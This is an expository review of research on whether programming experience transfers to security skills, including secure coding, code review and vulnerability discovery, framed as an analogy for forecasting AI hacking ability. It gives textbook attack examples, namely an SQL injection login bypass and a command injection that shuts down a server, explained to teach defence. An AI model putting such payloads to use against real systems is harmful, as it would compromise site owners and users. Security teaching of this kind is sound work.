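# Whether Programming Skill Brings Hacking Skill: Evidence from Human Professionals and Its Use as an Analogy for AI

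## What transfer between programming and security means

Programming is writing instructions for a computer to carry out. Software security deals with people who try to make those instructions do something the software's owner meant to forbid, such as opening a stranger's account or copying a customer list. A flaw that lets someone do this is a vulnerability, and an input or program that uses the flaw is an exploit. Programmers create most vulnerabilities by mistake during ordinary work, and the people who find them study the same code in the same languages. This overlap suggests that someone who builds software well already has much of the skill needed to attack or defend it. A company that moves a developer onto its security team assumes this, as does a forecaster who expects an AI system that writes good code to be good at breaking it.

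Psychologists have studied transfer, the effect of learning one skill on performance at another, for more than a century. Applying their work to software takes some care because "security skill" covers at least four tasks, and a person may be good at one and barely able to do another.

### One login function, four tasks

Take the function behind a website's login page. It receives a name and a password from a visitor and checks them against a database of accounts. Databases accept requests, or queries, as text in a language named SQL, and the quickest way to write the function is to paste whatever the visitor typed straight into the text of the query:

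```
"SELECT id FROM users WHERE name = '" + name + "' AND password = '" + password + "'"
```

The single quotes mark where a value begins and ends, so a visitor who types a single quote can end the value early. If the name is `alice' --`, the quote after "alice" ends the value, and the two hyphens turn the rest of the line, including the password check, into a comment, which the database skips. This attack, called SQL injection, logs the visitor in as Alice because the query now checks only the name.

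Secure coding means writing software without vulnerabilities. Here the programmer needs to make only a small change, sending the query with blanks in it and the name and password separately, so that the database never reads them as SQL. A programmer can do this out of habit, because a tutorial did it that way or the team requires it, without ever having seen an injection. The hard part is doing it every time, since a site may contain three hundred queries and a single unsafe query is enough for an attack.

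Recognising a flaw in given code is a different task. A reader who is shown the login function and asked whether anything is wrong with it has to know that pasted input is dangerous, or work it out by asking what happens when the name contains a quote. She does not need to know how to fix the flaw, and she might struggle to write the function herself.

Someone searching unfamiliar software for flaws, without being told which function to check, may face a few hundred thousand lines of other people's code, or may have only the login page. They have to find where outside input enters, follow it through functions that rename and alter it, and guess which parts the developers neglected. The main login page may be safe while a query that pastes in user input remains in an old password-reset form that nobody has opened for years. Much of this work is deciding where to look and when to give up on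 a trail, and writing code to a specification gives little practice in either.

Building an exploit starts from a known flaw. The exploit for the bare function above is nine characters long, but real sites are usually harder to exploit. Some database products treat the two hyphens as a comment only when a space follows them. A competent site also stores scrambled versions of its passwords and compares them in its own code after fetching the account, so an attacker gains nothing by cutting off the end of the query and has to find another use for the flaw. The exploit builder needs to know how a particular product behaves on inputs its makers never expected, and often has to learn this by trial and error.

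Hacking ability consists of vulnerability discovery and exploitation, and does not include secure coding. Recognizing vulnerabilities is part of both programming and hacking, since a reviewer does it when checking a colleague's work and someone searching for vulnerabilities does it many times a day.

All four tasks depend on the same facts about what SQL does with a quotation mark, how a program joins two pieces of text, and where the contents of a web form end up. A working web programmer already knows most of these. She may not know the recognized kinds of flaw or the quirks of particular products. She may also lack the patience to search for flaws and what practitioners call the security mindset, which is the habit of asking how a system could be made to fail or be misused.

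### Shared knowledge and separate skills

The classic work on transfer suggests that shared facts may not be enough. In *The Influence of Improvement in One Mental Function*, Thorndike and Woodworth (1901) trained people to mark every word on a printed page that contained both an e and an s, a task somewhat like scanning code for a known flaw. They tested them before and after on marking other kinds of words. In another experiment in the series, people practised estimating the areas of rectangles and learned the true area after each guess. They improved, but all except one improved less on other shapes than on shapes like those they had practised. Thorndike and Woodworth concluded that practice on one task improves another only where the two have identical elements, and that even very similar tasks rarely improve equally.

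Later researchers call this the common elements theory, and the distinction between near and far transfer comes from it. Sala, Aksayli and colleagues (2019), in *Near and Far Transfer in Cognitive Training*, define near transfer as skill carrying over between similar domains, and far transfer as skill carrying over between domains with little or no relation. In their example, analytic geometry should help a student with calculus, but there is no clear reason why Latin sentence structure should.

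By that definition, programming and security look near because they share languages, tools and facts. But two tasks can share facts and still require different skills. According to *Transfer of Training Between Cognitive Subskills*, a theory of skill learning called ACT predicts that practice in writing programs will not carry over to understanding them, even though both depend on knowing what the same instructions mean. If that prediction held in full, ten years of writing queries would not help a programmer read someone else's. This seems too strong for working programmers, who read code all day, but it is still a reason not to assume that tasks requiring the same knowledge also require the same skills.

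Expertise can be surprisingly narrow. In one memory experiment, a student practised until he could repeat very long strings of digits, but when the test switched to letters, he was back to about seven. Sala and colleagues cite research in which experts did much worse in another sub-domain of their own field.

A striking recent case comes from arithmetic. Banerjee, Bhattacharjee and colleagues (2025), in *Children's arithmetic skills do not transfer between applied and academic mathematics*, gave Indian schoolchildren a market problem that more than a third of children working in markets could solve. One per cent of the schoolchildren got it right, although they were the more accurate group on simple abstract problems. The 1,436 working children whom Banerjee and colleagues surveyed in Kolkata and Delhi nearly all handled complex calculations at their stalls. The operations are the same in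 both places, so on paper this is about as near as transfer gets. (Working children and schoolchildren differ in much besides arithmetic practice, so the gap between the groups does not measure the effect of schooling alone.)

Transfer can fail for reasons other than missing knowledge. *Transfer*, a review for teachers of biology and the life sciences, distinguishes students who never learned the earlier material, students who learned it but do not realise that it applies, and students who see that it applies but cannot use it. A programmer who fails to exploit the login flaw could be in any of these groups. She may not know that a quotation mark ends a value in SQL, she may know this but not connect it with what a visitor types, or she may see the danger but be unable to write a working exploit.

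Whether programming and security are close or far apart depends on what one compares. In *When and where do we apply what we learn?*, Barnett and Ceci (2002) blamed a century of inconclusive argument about transfer on vagueness about what was being compared, and proposed nine dimensions along which a learned skill and its new use can differ. Three concern what transfers: the skill itself, the measured change in performance, and the demands on memory. The other six concern the setting: field of knowledge, place, time, purpose, social situation, and the form the task takes.

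Writing a login function and attacking it draw on similar knowledge but serve very different purposes. The demands on memory also depend on the task. Someone told that the function contains an injection vulnerability only has to carry out a procedure, while someone given the whole site has to notice the opportunity unaided. Programming skill might help most with secure coding and recognising vulnerabilities, and least with searching for them and building exploits. This is only a guess, because a task can be close to programming on one dimension and far from it on another, and nobody has established how much each dimension matters.

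### What later reviews found

Sala and colleagues pooled existing meta-analyses, covering 332 samples and nearly 22,000 participants, of programs meant to improve general cognitive ability: working-memory exercises, chess, music lessons and video games. Working-memory training improved performance on other memory tasks by 0.30 standard deviations relative to untrained groups, and by 0.19 after they corrected for publication bias and counted only studies whose control group did a comparably demanding activity. For far transfer, to abilities such as reasoning and language, the effect was 0.12 before these corrections and 0.01 after. With the other programs included, the corrected far-transfer effect was zero. They call the failure of trained skills to generalise "an invariant of human cognition".

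Barnett and Ceci argued that a single number for far transfer is misguided because it averages over situations that have little in common. This objection is much weaker within these programs, because no real variation between programs or populations remained after Sala and colleagues made their corrections, so the nine dimensions had nothing to explain. The objection still applies outside these programs. The participants did general mental exercise and took a test straight afterwards, which is very different from writing database code for years and then trying to break it.

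The evidence for transfer is stronger for programming lessons. *The Cognitive Benefits of Learning Computer Programming* (Scherer, Siddiq and Sánchez Viveros, 2018) combined 105 studies and found an effect of 0.75 for near transfer and 0.47 for far transfer (95 per cent interval 0.35 to 0.59). Students who learned to program did better in creative thinking, mathematics and reasoning, with the smallest gains in literacy and general school achievement. The effects were larger where the control group had received no comparable teaching, and larger in published studies than in unpublished ones. Both patterns suggest that the true effects are smaller, but the difference from 0.01 is too large to dismiss.

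The near-transfer figure from Scherer and colleagues measures how much programming lessons raised scores on tests of programming skill, which many people would simply call learning. Their definition of programming skill also includes evaluating code, so spotting the flaw in the login function might count as programming, but breaking into the site would not.

Neither review contains a security task, so a positive result for programming lessons and mathematics is poor evidence that programming skill transfers to hacking. A null result for chess and reasoning is also poor evidence against transfer, because programming and hacking share much more knowledge. The reviews are more useful as a lesson in method, since an apparent effect of 0.12 disappeared once the comparisons were fair.

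### What would count as evidence

The most direct design measures the same people on both tasks. For example, researchers could ask each participant to write a login function and then try to break into a site someone else built. If the better programmers are no better at breaking in than the weaker ones, that is strong evidence against transfer. If they are better, programming may have taught them something useful for attack, or they may be quick learners who would have done well at both. Sala and colleagues favour the second explanation for people who do well in several fields. Scherer and colleagues apply the same caution to a study of 1,251 Spanish pupils, in which scores on a test of computational thinking (close to what they mean by programming skill) correlated at 0.67 with problem solving. They do not treat the correlation as evidence of transfer because the study did not vary the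 pupils' training.

The other design compares groups that differ only in programming skill. Ideally, a researcher randomly assigns people to learn programming or something equally demanding, tests their hacking before and after, and scores what they do rather than what they report about themselves. Sala and colleagues accepted only studies with a control group, a test beforehand, participants who were not self-selected, and objective measures. By their figures, a study with 20 people in each group can reliably detect only effect sizes of 0.8 or 0.9 and above, while detecting an effect size of 0.30 takes about 175 people in each group. An experiment with a few dozen developers that finds no difference is therefore weak evidence against transfer.

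Programmers could also learn hacking faster than non-programmers, even if they start with no hacking skill. An experiment that tests people only once, when they first see a vulnerable site, would not measure this. Faster learning would matter a lot to an employer choosing whom to train.

Researchers who cannot run such experiments often use job titles and years of service instead. A title shows what somebody was hired to do, but it may be a poor guide to which of the four tasks they have practised. A "security analyst" may spend the week on audits, and a "software engineer" may never have written a database query. Years of service do not show how somebody spent the time, which is what matters if skill is as specific as the transfer research suggests.

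Allodi, Cremonini and colleagues (2018), in *The Effect of Security Education and Expertise on Security Assessments*, tested how informative such labels are. They recruited 35 master's students with no security training, 19 with three or four years of it, and 19 security professionals with a median of six years' experience. Each participant had 90 minutes to rate thirty vulnerabilities from short written descriptions, using the seven measures of a standard severity scale, and the researchers checked the ratings against the official ones. In judging whether an attack would make a system unavailable, trained students' odds of error were 0.36 times those of untrained students, and professionals' odds were 0.34 times. Professionals were clearly more accurate than trained students on only one of the seven measures, whether the attack needs a victim to do something.

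Both groups of students had studied programming, databases and operating systems, so a general computing education alone had not brought the untrained group up to the level of the trained one. The comparison is rough because the students had chosen their degrees and came from different universities, and Allodi and colleagues acknowledge that they could not control for differences in background. The participants also rated described flaws without reading code or attacking anything, so the study did not test any of the four tasks. Years of experience can sometimes be a useful measure. Allodi and colleagues cite an experiment with developers recruited from GitHub, a site for sharing code, in which years of programming experience was the only factor that made a statistically significant difference on simple security programming tasks.

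Companies now train AI systems heavily to write code, and forecasters want to know whether this will also give them hacking ability without any training in attack. Evidence from human programmers can help with that forecast only to the extent that skills transfer in AI systems roughly as they do in people.

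## Whether experienced programmers write safer code

Programmers practise secure coding more than the other three security tasks, so it is the natural place to look first for transfer. If years of building software teach people to build it safely, experienced programmers should leave fewer vulnerabilities in their code than novices do. Researchers have tested this several times, mostly by asking developers to write or read small programs and comparing the results with their self-reported years of programming. Experience was associated with safer code in some experiments and made no measurable difference in others. In the experiment with the clearest figures, the difference was small.

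### GitHub users and freelancers

Acar, Stransky and colleagues (2017), in *Security Developer Studies with GitHub Users*, tested whether GitHub users, who are fairly easy to reach, could stand in for professional developers in security experiments. They gave 307 of them tasks that included storing login credentials, encrypting data and writing a service that shortens web addresses. Allodi and colleagues cite this experiment for its finding that participants who reported more years of experience wrote more secure code. The tasks come up in paid work and have standard safe solutions, so an experienced programmer may only need to remember what she did last time.

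Jost, Horstmann and colleagues (2026), in *The Impact of AI-Assisted Development on Software Security*, used a longer task and published more detail. They recruited 159 developers through Upwork, a freelance marketplace, and paid each $60 to finish a small Python web application in which users keep a list of links to their own websites. Participants had to write the code for registering, logging in, and adding and deleting websites. The instructions asked everyone to pay attention to security. A third of the participants worked without AI, a third used the free version of Google's AI assistant Gemini, and a third used the paid version.

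Two researchers read every submission and scored it from 0 to 5, giving one point for each of five vulnerabilities that the code avoided. The five were SQL injection, unsafe password storage, failure to check that input has the right form, cross-site scripting and cross-site request forgery. Cross-site scripting lets one visitor plant a script that runs in another visitor's browser. Cross-site request forgery lets a hostile page make a logged-in user's browser send requests that the user never intended. Jost and colleagues left out 21 submissions that did not work and analysed the other 138.

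Scores averaged 1.81 without AI, 2.07 with free Gemini and 2.26 with paid Gemini, so a typical participant told to think about security still left about three of the five vulnerabilities in the code. Participants had been programming for 6.5 years on average, and those with more experience scored somewhat higher. The correlation was 0.2 (p = 0.018), so experience accounts for about 4 per cent of the variation in scores.

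Jost and colleagues also estimated the effect of experience while holding constant other factors such as the use of Gemini, but the paper gives two different results. In the text, one standard deviation more programming experience, or about five years, multiplies the odds of avoiding a vulnerability by 1.43 (95 per cent interval 1.14 to 1.81). This multiplier, called the odds ratio, is 1.23 (1.05 to 1.45) in the table for what should be the same model, and another sentence in the text gives a 23 per cent rise, which matches the table. Each odds ratio is consistent with its own interval and p-value, so the paper more likely mixes figures from two versions of the analysis than contains a typing error.

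The lower odds ratio, 1.23, seems the better one to use because it fits the raw correlation. With a correlation of 0.2 and scores that varied by about one point, five more years of experience go with roughly a fifth of a point. Starting from the average score of about 2.05, an odds ratio of 1.23 gives a gain of a quarter of a point, and 1.43 gives nearly half a point. A developer with twenty years of experience would score about 2.8 out of 5 using the lower ratio and about 3.3 using the higher one. That is a real improvement, but her site would still have around two of the five vulnerabilities.

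Part of this effect may have little to do with writing code. Two-thirds of the working submissions came from people using Gemini, and eleven of them described using their own knowledge to assess its output. Jost and colleagues conclude that Gemini cannot fully replace programming experience, but their data support this only weakly. In their table, paid Gemini has an odds ratio of 1.54 compared with no AI, about the same as ten extra years of programming. This advantage narrowly missed statistical significance after they corrected for comparing three groups (p = 0.065). It would be inconsistent to put much weight on the effect of experience while dismissing that of paid Gemini.

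Security experience did not help. Participants who reported some averaged 1.95, compared with 2.20 for those who reported none. The odds ratio is 0.77 in the table (p = 0.15) and 0.75 in the text (p = 0.058), so the difference may well be due to chance. Most of the difference comes from people with paid Gemini, among whom those with security experience averaged 2.00 and those without it 2.68. Without AI, the two groups averaged 1.80 and 1.81. Jost and colleagues suggest that a security background made people overconfident, or that people without one relied more on Gemini. The second explanation fits the figures better, since overconfidence should also have hurt people who worked without AI.

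The study also defined "security experience" very broadly. Of the 159 participants, 45 had taken a course or some training and 42 had built a security application or implemented a security measure, but only ten had worked at a security company and three had a degree in security. The study found that a little exposure to security did not lead to safer code, but it is a weak test of whether security professionals write safer code.

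The types of vulnerability are more revealing than the totals. Among submissions from participants without AI, 21 per cent were open to SQL injection, 79 per cent to cross-site scripting and 96 per cent to cross-site request forgery. Across the three groups, nineteen participants said they had taken measures against SQL injection, four mentioned request forgery and two mentioned cross-site scripting. Ordinary programming may teach people only the few dangers that programmers often warn each other about. Jost and colleagues break the vulnerabilities down by use of Gemini, not by experience, so their figures cannot settle whether experience has this effect.

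### Code that does more than it seems to

Programmers build most software from ready-made functions, which they use through an application programming interface, or API. Some of these functions behave in ways that few programmers expect. In *API Blindspots*, Oliveira, Lin and colleagues (2018) tested whether experience protects programmers from "blindspots", which are misunderstandings of such functions that can lead a programmer to introduce a vulnerability.

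Oliveira and colleagues recruited 109 Java developers, 70 professionals and 39 students, and gave each of them six short programs to read. Four of the programs used a function with a known blindspot. For each program, the developers explained what the code did and answered a multiple-choice question. On the blindspot programs, they could answer correctly only by seeing what could go wrong. The researchers did not tell them that the experiment was about security.

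One of the programs sets the date on a Windows server. It takes the new date as text, adds it to the end of the `DATE` command, and runs the result. This is the same mistake as pasting a visitor's name into an SQL query. If someone enters `10-12-2015 && shutdown /s`, the server changes its date and then turns itself off. The right answer was that the method might do more than change the date.

Developers answered 46 per cent of the questions correctly when the program had no blindspot and 29 per cent when it had one. None of the three self-reported measures of expertise (years of programming, knowledge of a range of programming technologies, and skill in Java) predicted who would do better on the blindspot programs.

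The odds ratio for years of programming is 0.81, but the estimate is very imprecise. Its interval runs from 0.15 to 4.45, so the data are about as consistent with a large harm from experience as with a fourfold benefit. For programs without a blindspot, the odds ratio is 3.47 (0.71 to 17.06). The two intervals overlap far too much to show that experience helps people understand ordinary code but not dangerous code. The estimates for the other two measures are more precise, at 0.93 (0.72 to 1.19) for knowledge of programming technologies and 1.11 (0.85 to 1.45) for skill in Java. They give better grounds for doubting that expertise matters much here.

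Brun, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *Blindspots in Python and Java APIs Result in Vulnerable Code*, repeated the experiment in Python with 129 new developers and 22 new programs. One program used the function `input`, which in older versions of Python runs whatever the user types as code. Developers solved 74 per cent of the programs without a blindspot and 36 per cent of those with one, a wider gap than in Java. Again, neither years of programming nor the other measures of expertise made a detectable difference, and Brun and colleagues write that long-time professionals made mistakes as often as relative novices.

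Brun and colleagues also tried to show that experience has no effect, rather than one too small for them to detect. They used Bayes factors, which compare how well the data fit an effect with how well they fit no effect. They took any value below 0.33 as support for no effect, and the values for experience and expertise were below 0.0001. These results are hard to take at face value. A sample of 125 people (four had missing data) cannot produce evidence that strong unless the hypothesis of an effect allows for implausibly large ones, in which case the test favors no effect almost automatically. The sounder conclusion is that they looked for a benefit of experience and did not find one.

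In both languages, developers rated the programs with blindspots as no harder, no less clear and no less familiar than the others. They apparently did not sense that anything was wrong, which helps explain why experience would not protect them. A programmer can use a function like `input` for ten years without trouble because it does something surprising only when a user types something hostile. In ordinary work, programmers quickly find out when their code fails, but they get very little feedback on whether someone could misuse it.

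Brun and colleagues suggest instead that novices make mistakes because they lack knowledge, while veterans make similar mistakes because they are overconfident. Their data could not show whether confident developers were more often right, so this remains a guess.

Two personal traits did predict success, though neither did in both languages. In Java, developers who scored higher on openness, which is related to curiosity and imagination, did better on blindspot programs, with an odds ratio of 1.18 per point. In Python, openness made no difference, but developers with better long-term memory did better. Long-term memory was the only one of seven cognitive abilities tested that showed an effect (p = 0.02), and one such result in seven would not be very surprising by chance.

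### What developers know and what they build

Short exercises may not resemble the months of work that go into a real website. *Vulnerability Factors in New Web Applications*, by Bau, Wang and colleagues at Stanford University, examined 27 complete applications. Silicon Valley start-ups had built 19 of them, and the researchers hired freelancers to build the other eight to a single specification for a photo-sharing site for youth sports teams. The researchers ran four commercial scanners, which probe a site automatically from the outside, and counted confirmed cross-site scripting and injection vulnerabilities per thousand lines of code. The developers also took a twelve-question quiz with material from an undergraduate security course.

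The freelancers' applications had 1.76 injection vulnerabilities per thousand lines, and the start-ups' had 0.44 (p = 0.027). On the quiz questions about injection, the freelancers scored 56 per cent and the start-up developers scored 70 per cent, a difference that could easily be chance (p = 0.33). Bau and colleagues therefore attributed the gap in vulnerabilities more to motivation than to knowledge. Freelancers bid against each other for work, often from customers who cannot check its quality, and leaving out a security measure makes no visible difference to the finished site.

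Developers who scored higher on a security quiz wrote somewhat safer code, but the correlation was weak. Across all 27 applications, the correlation between quiz score and the rate of injection vulnerabilities was -0.36, which just missed statistical significance (p = 0.066). For cross-site scripting it was -0.21 (p = 0.31). The correlation was stronger for start-ups than for freelancers in every category.

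Bau and colleagues inspected the freelancers' databases and found that the way they stored passwords did not always match what they knew. Safe sites mix a different random value, a salt, into each password before scrambling it into a hash. One of the eight freelancers described this method in the quiz and used it on the site. Another left the salt out of his quiz answer but used one on the site, apparently because he had copied the code from somewhere. Two others wrote that passwords needed hashing but stored them as plain text. Later password-storage experiments have examined why people do this.

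These comparisons need caution. The scanners found only a fifth to a third of the known vulnerabilities in a test site. They could not get beyond the first page of two start-up applications that relied heavily on scripts running in the browser, so they may have missed vulnerabilities there. A few applications also dominate the averages. For cross-site scripting and injection together, two of the 19 start-ups account for about three-quarters of the start-ups' total rate, and one freelancer accounts for about 70 per cent of the freelancers'. The start-ups had volunteered in exchange for security reports, so they may have cared more about security than most.

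The study is also better evidence about security knowledge and working conditions than about years of programming. Its closest measure of seniority is price. Bau and colleagues hired freelancers at three price levels, from under $1,000 to over $2,500, and saw no clear relation between price and vulnerabilities, but with eight sites they could have detected only a very strong one.

The developers' tools also seem to have mattered. Applications written in PHP had about four times as many injection vulnerabilities per thousand lines as the rest (1.66 against 0.42). Bau and colleagues suspect this is because PHP developers tended to write their own database queries. Most of them worked without a framework, a ready-made base for an application that can handle such queries safely by default, while all the Python and Ruby developers used one.

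A 2017 experiment that Acar led compared how secure people's code was when they used different Python cryptographic libraries, which are collections of ready-made encryption functions. Oliveira and colleagues report that the participants wanted simpler interfaces and documentation with secure, easy-to-use examples. Jost and colleagues cite an earlier laboratory study of 54 Android developers, in which those who used the question-and-answer site Stack Overflow wrote less secure code than those who used official documentation or books. A novice with a good library and good documentation may well write safer code than a veteran without them, so a study that measured only years of experience would make it look as though experience had no effect.

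### Why the experiments disagree

The studies used different tasks, which should affect their results. Acar and colleagues and Jost and colleagues had people write code for common jobs with known safe solutions, and Jost and colleagues told them to attend to security. In the blindspot experiments, people read code that was dangerous because of an obscure detail, and they were not prompted to think about security. Programmers could plausibly learn known solutions over years of work without becoming more suspicious of familiar functions. This cannot be the whole explanation, though, because one of the password-storage experiments had students write code and found no significant effect of their years of Java experience.

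The studies also differ in their participants. *API Blindspots* classes 70 participants as professionals and 39 as students, but the professionals had been programming for 6.3 years on average and the students for 5.8. That six-month difference gives little reason to expect the professionals to do much better. Both blindspot experiments recruited developers through flyers, social media, personal contacts and word of mouth, while Acar and colleagues used GitHub and Jost and colleagues used Upwork. *Where to Recruit for Security Development Studies* (2022), which compares six developer samples, notes that researchers often do not know what to expect from a given kind of participant, which makes results hard to compare.

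All four experiments on experience also relied on participants' own reports of it, and some answers in these surveys are clearly unreliable. One participant in the Gemini experiment reported finishing a task in one minute that took the others over two hours on average. Such errors usually hide a real relationship rather than create a false one. Brun and colleagues considered testing expertise directly, but decided that a test would make the session too long or leave time for fewer programs.

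Even an accurate count would not show whether experience made the code safer. People who have programmed for twenty years are those who stayed in the job, and they may have been more careful from the start. Jost and colleagues also mention that experienced developers may have had more time to spend on security. Researchers cannot randomly assign people to ten years of programming, so a correlation like theirs gives at best an upper limit on how much the practice itself taught, and only if poor measurement has not hidden part of the effect.

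Chance may account for much of the remaining disagreement. If the true correlation between experience and security were 0.2 in every experiment, as it was in the Gemini one, a sample of 109 would produce a statistically significant result only about 55 per cent of the time, a sample of 125 about 61 per cent, and a sample of 307 about 94 per cent. Blindspot experiments with the two smaller samples would both miss the effect almost one time in five. Jost and colleagues chose their sample size to compare the three AI conditions, and with 138 working submissions they had roughly a 65 per cent chance of detecting the effect of experience that they reported. The blindspot experiments are therefore fairly good evidence against a large benefit from experience, but poor evidence against a small one.

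## Whether programmers can spot flaws in existing code

A programmer may write safe code without being able to recognise unsafe code. Habit and good libraries can protect her own work, but they help much less when she reviews someone else's, because she has to see what an attacker could do with code that its author thought was fine.

The blindspot experiments tested a small part of this skill, since developers read a few lines and answered a question about them. A real reviewer has a whole application to read and is not told which lines matter.

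### Thirty reviewers and seven known flaws

*Towards Evidence-Based Assessment of Factors Contributing to the Introduction and Detection*, a dissertation from the University of California, Berkeley, describes the experiment closest to a real review. The researchers hired 30 developers to read the code of a small content management system, which is software for publishing and editing a website. The researchers knew of seven vulnerabilities in the code, of three types: SQL injection, cross-site scripting and cross-site request forgery. The developers knew they were doing a security review.

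None of the 30 reviewers found all seven flaws, but this rules out only extremely good reviewers. A reviewer with an even chance of finding each flaw would find all seven only once in 128 attempts, and a group of 30 such reviewers would produce no perfect score 79 per cent of the time. Even if each reviewer had a 70 per cent chance of finding each flaw, there would be about an 8 per cent chance that nobody found them all. The researchers also concluded that overall effectiveness was low and varied significantly from one reviewer to another, which is more informative than the lack of a perfect score.

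Neither experience nor education correlated with how well a reviewer did. Allodi and colleagues describe the same experiment slightly differently, reporting that education made no difference but that reviewers with more years in security found fewer vulnerabilities. The researchers concluded only that more experience does not necessarily make a reviewer more accurate or effective, and a sample of 30 cannot support a stronger conclusion. If the true correlation between experience and effectiveness were 0.2, as it was between experience and safe code in the Gemini experiment, a study of 30 reviewers would detect it only about 18 per cent of the time, compared with about 81 per cent for a correlation of 0.5. So experience probably does not have a large effect on this kind of review, but it could easily have a small one.

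Some evidence does suggest that experience helps. *SeRe* (2026), which presents a dataset of security-related code reviews, summarises a study by Paul and colleagues of Chromium OS, Google's open-source operating system. They found that whether a review detects a security defect depends partly on the reviewer's experience, as well as the time spent and the complexity of the code. Experience there may partly mean familiarity with the project, which the 30 hired reviewers could not have had.

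The hired reviewers also reported vulnerabilities that did not exist, and those who made more false reports tended to make more correct ones. Some reviewers probably needed less evidence to call something a flaw. Someone who reports every database query and every form will catch more real vulnerabilities than a cautious colleague, even if she is no better at telling safe code from unsafe code. The number of real vulnerabilities a reviewer finds therefore depends on willingness to guess as well as skill.

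### How many reviewers a team needs

If one reviewer misses most of the flaws, the obvious remedy is to hire more. Suppose each reviewer finds a given flaw with probability *p*, and that one reviewer's success tells you nothing about another's. A single reviewer misses the flaw with probability 1 − *p*, and *n* reviewers all miss it with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The chance that at least one of them finds it is

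1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

With *p* = 0.3, one reviewer has a 30 per cent chance of catching a given flaw, three have a 66 per cent chance and nine have a 96 per cent chance. A team is less likely to catch all of several flaws, because it can miss any one of them. For seven flaws, the chance of catching them all is the chance of catching one raised to the seventh power.

| Chance that one reviewer finds a given flaw | Reviewers needed for a 95% chance of catching that flaw | Reviewers needed for a 95% chance of catching all seven |
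|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | 47 |
| 20% | 14 | 23 |
| 30% | 9 | 14 |
| 50% | 5 | 8 |

These numbers are already discouraging for a small application with seven flaws, and they are optimistic because they assume that every flaw is equally easy to find. Suppose instead that half the flaws are easy, with a 55 per cent chance that any one reviewer finds them, and half are hard, with a 5 per cent chance. The average is still 30 per cent, but nine reviewers now catch almost all the easy flaws and only 37 per cent of the hard ones, or 68 per cent overall instead of 96. Catching 95 per cent of the flaws would take 45 reviewers, because the extra reviewers would mostly find the easy flaws again.

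Reviewers who learned from the same tutorials and worry about the same few dangers will miss the same flaws, even if they never speak to each other. In the extreme case, if nobody with a certain background can see a particular tenth of the flaws, a team with only that background will never find more than 90 per cent of them, however large it grows.

Differences between reviewers distort the formula much less. If a manager picks her team at random, the chance of catching any one flaw depends only on the reviewers' average chance of finding it, however much they differ. But she could save a lot of money by knowing which reviewers are good, since five with a 50 per cent chance each do about as well as 29 with a 10 per cent chance. Experience and education did not identify the good reviewers in the Berkeley experiment, though, so she would probably have to test candidates on code whose flaws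 she already knows.

There is some evidence that reviewers share blind spots. In *SeRe*, Yu and colleagues found that reviewers often flagged race conditions and resource leaks but often missed cross-site scripting and SQL injection. A race condition is a fault that depends on which of two operations finishes first, and a resource leak is a failure to release something such as memory or a database connection. Both can make software crash or slow down without an attacker, so programmers run into them in ordinary work. An injection vulnerability, much like the functions in the blindspot experiments, causes no trouble until somebody exploits it.

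*SeRe* also reports Thompson and Wagner's analysis of 3,126 open-source projects. Projects that reviewed their code thoroughly had markedly fewer vulnerabilities, but the number of reviewers had little impact. Additional reviewers may mostly repeat what the first one saw, a second reviewer may skim because she trusts the first, or projects may assign more people to riskier code. A correlation across projects cannot separate these explanations, but all three are reasons not to trust the simple formula.

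### Sixty-three students and a medical records system

*Do I really need all this work to find vulnerabilities?* (Elder, Zahan and colleagues, 2022) compared four ways of finding flaws in OpenMRS, an open-source medical records system with almost four million lines of code. Much of the data came from 63 students in a graduate software security course at North Carolina State University. The 55 who described their background had a median of one year of industry experience, and most had done little security work before the course.

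Two of the techniques were manual. In systematic testing, students wrote test cases from a published security standard and carried them out step by step. In exploratory testing, they used the running system and tried whatever seemed promising. Neither required them to read the code, and Elder and colleagues say reading all of it by hand would be infeasible. The other two techniques used automatic tools. Dynamic tools send malformed inputs to the running system, and static tools scan the source code for suspicious patterns. A person then has to decide which of the tools' alerts are real.

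Students reported an average of 2.22 vulnerabilities per hour with exploratory testing, 1.17 with static tools, 0.69 with systematic testing and 0.55 with dynamic tools. Exploratory testing was significantly faster than each of the others. Its lead may be somewhat exaggerated, because the students recorded their own time and did the exploratory testing at the end of the course, when they knew the system best.

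Their results also show how much independent searchers overlap. For exploratory testing, 62 students worked alone for three hours each and submitted 484 reports. After the researchers removed duplicates and reports that were wrong or that they could not reproduce, 185 distinct vulnerabilities remained. That is about one per hour of student time, less than half the rate the students reported individually. For systematic testing, thirteen teams wrote more than 390 test cases, but the researchers kept only 86, partly because of quality and partly because the teams had independently written the same tests, generally for what Elder and colleagues call "easier security concepts".

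Changing the technique helped more than adding people would have. Exploratory testing found 185 vulnerabilities, 157 of which no other technique found. The researchers ran the static tools on the whole system themselves and found 823 vulnerabilities, only one of which the other techniques also found. Most of the 823 were minor, with 142 classed as more severe, compared with 165 of the 185 from exploratory testing. The Berkeley dissertation also supports changing the technique. In a separate study of nine programs built to the same specification, the researchers found that reading code and testing the running program from outside complement each other.

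The flaws that reviewers often miss when reading code were the ones that students found most easily by testing the running software. Students found 119 of the study's 150 more severe injection vulnerabilities, a category that includes cross-site scripting, through exploratory testing. To find a cross-site scripting flaw, a student can type a short script into a patient's intake form, save it, and open the page that displays the form to see whether the script runs. The tester gets an answer within seconds, while someone reading the code has to work out where the text will end up. The comparison between reviewers and students is loose because they were different people working on different systems, but it suggests that programmers miss injection flaws partly because reading code gives them no feedback.

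Exploratory testing does not always find so many vulnerabilities. Elder and colleagues were repeating earlier work by Austin and colleagues, who had tested three other medical systems. In that work, six people found eight vulnerabilities in one system in a combined 30 hours, one person found none in another in 15 hours, and one person found a single vulnerability in the third in 14 hours. Elder and colleagues note that their own total may have been higher because they had far more people. Their average per person was also higher, at 2.85 vulnerabilities against 1.33 at best in the earlier work, even though their head count included the three researchers who checked the students' reports.

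The OpenMRS study provides little evidence on whether programming skill transfers. All the students had studied security for a semester, so there was no untrained group to compare them with, and the paper does not report the exploratory results by industry experience. Searching a live system is also closer to vulnerability discovery than to recognising a flaw in code, and professional vulnerability finders work under very different conditions.

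### Judging a flaw that somebody else has found

Many companies give developers a static analysis tool and ask them to act on its warnings rather than search for flaws themselves. Baca, Petersen and colleagues (2009), in *Static Code Analysis to Detect Software Security Vulnerabilities*, point out that this practice assumes all developers can correctly identify a warning as a security threat that needs fixing.

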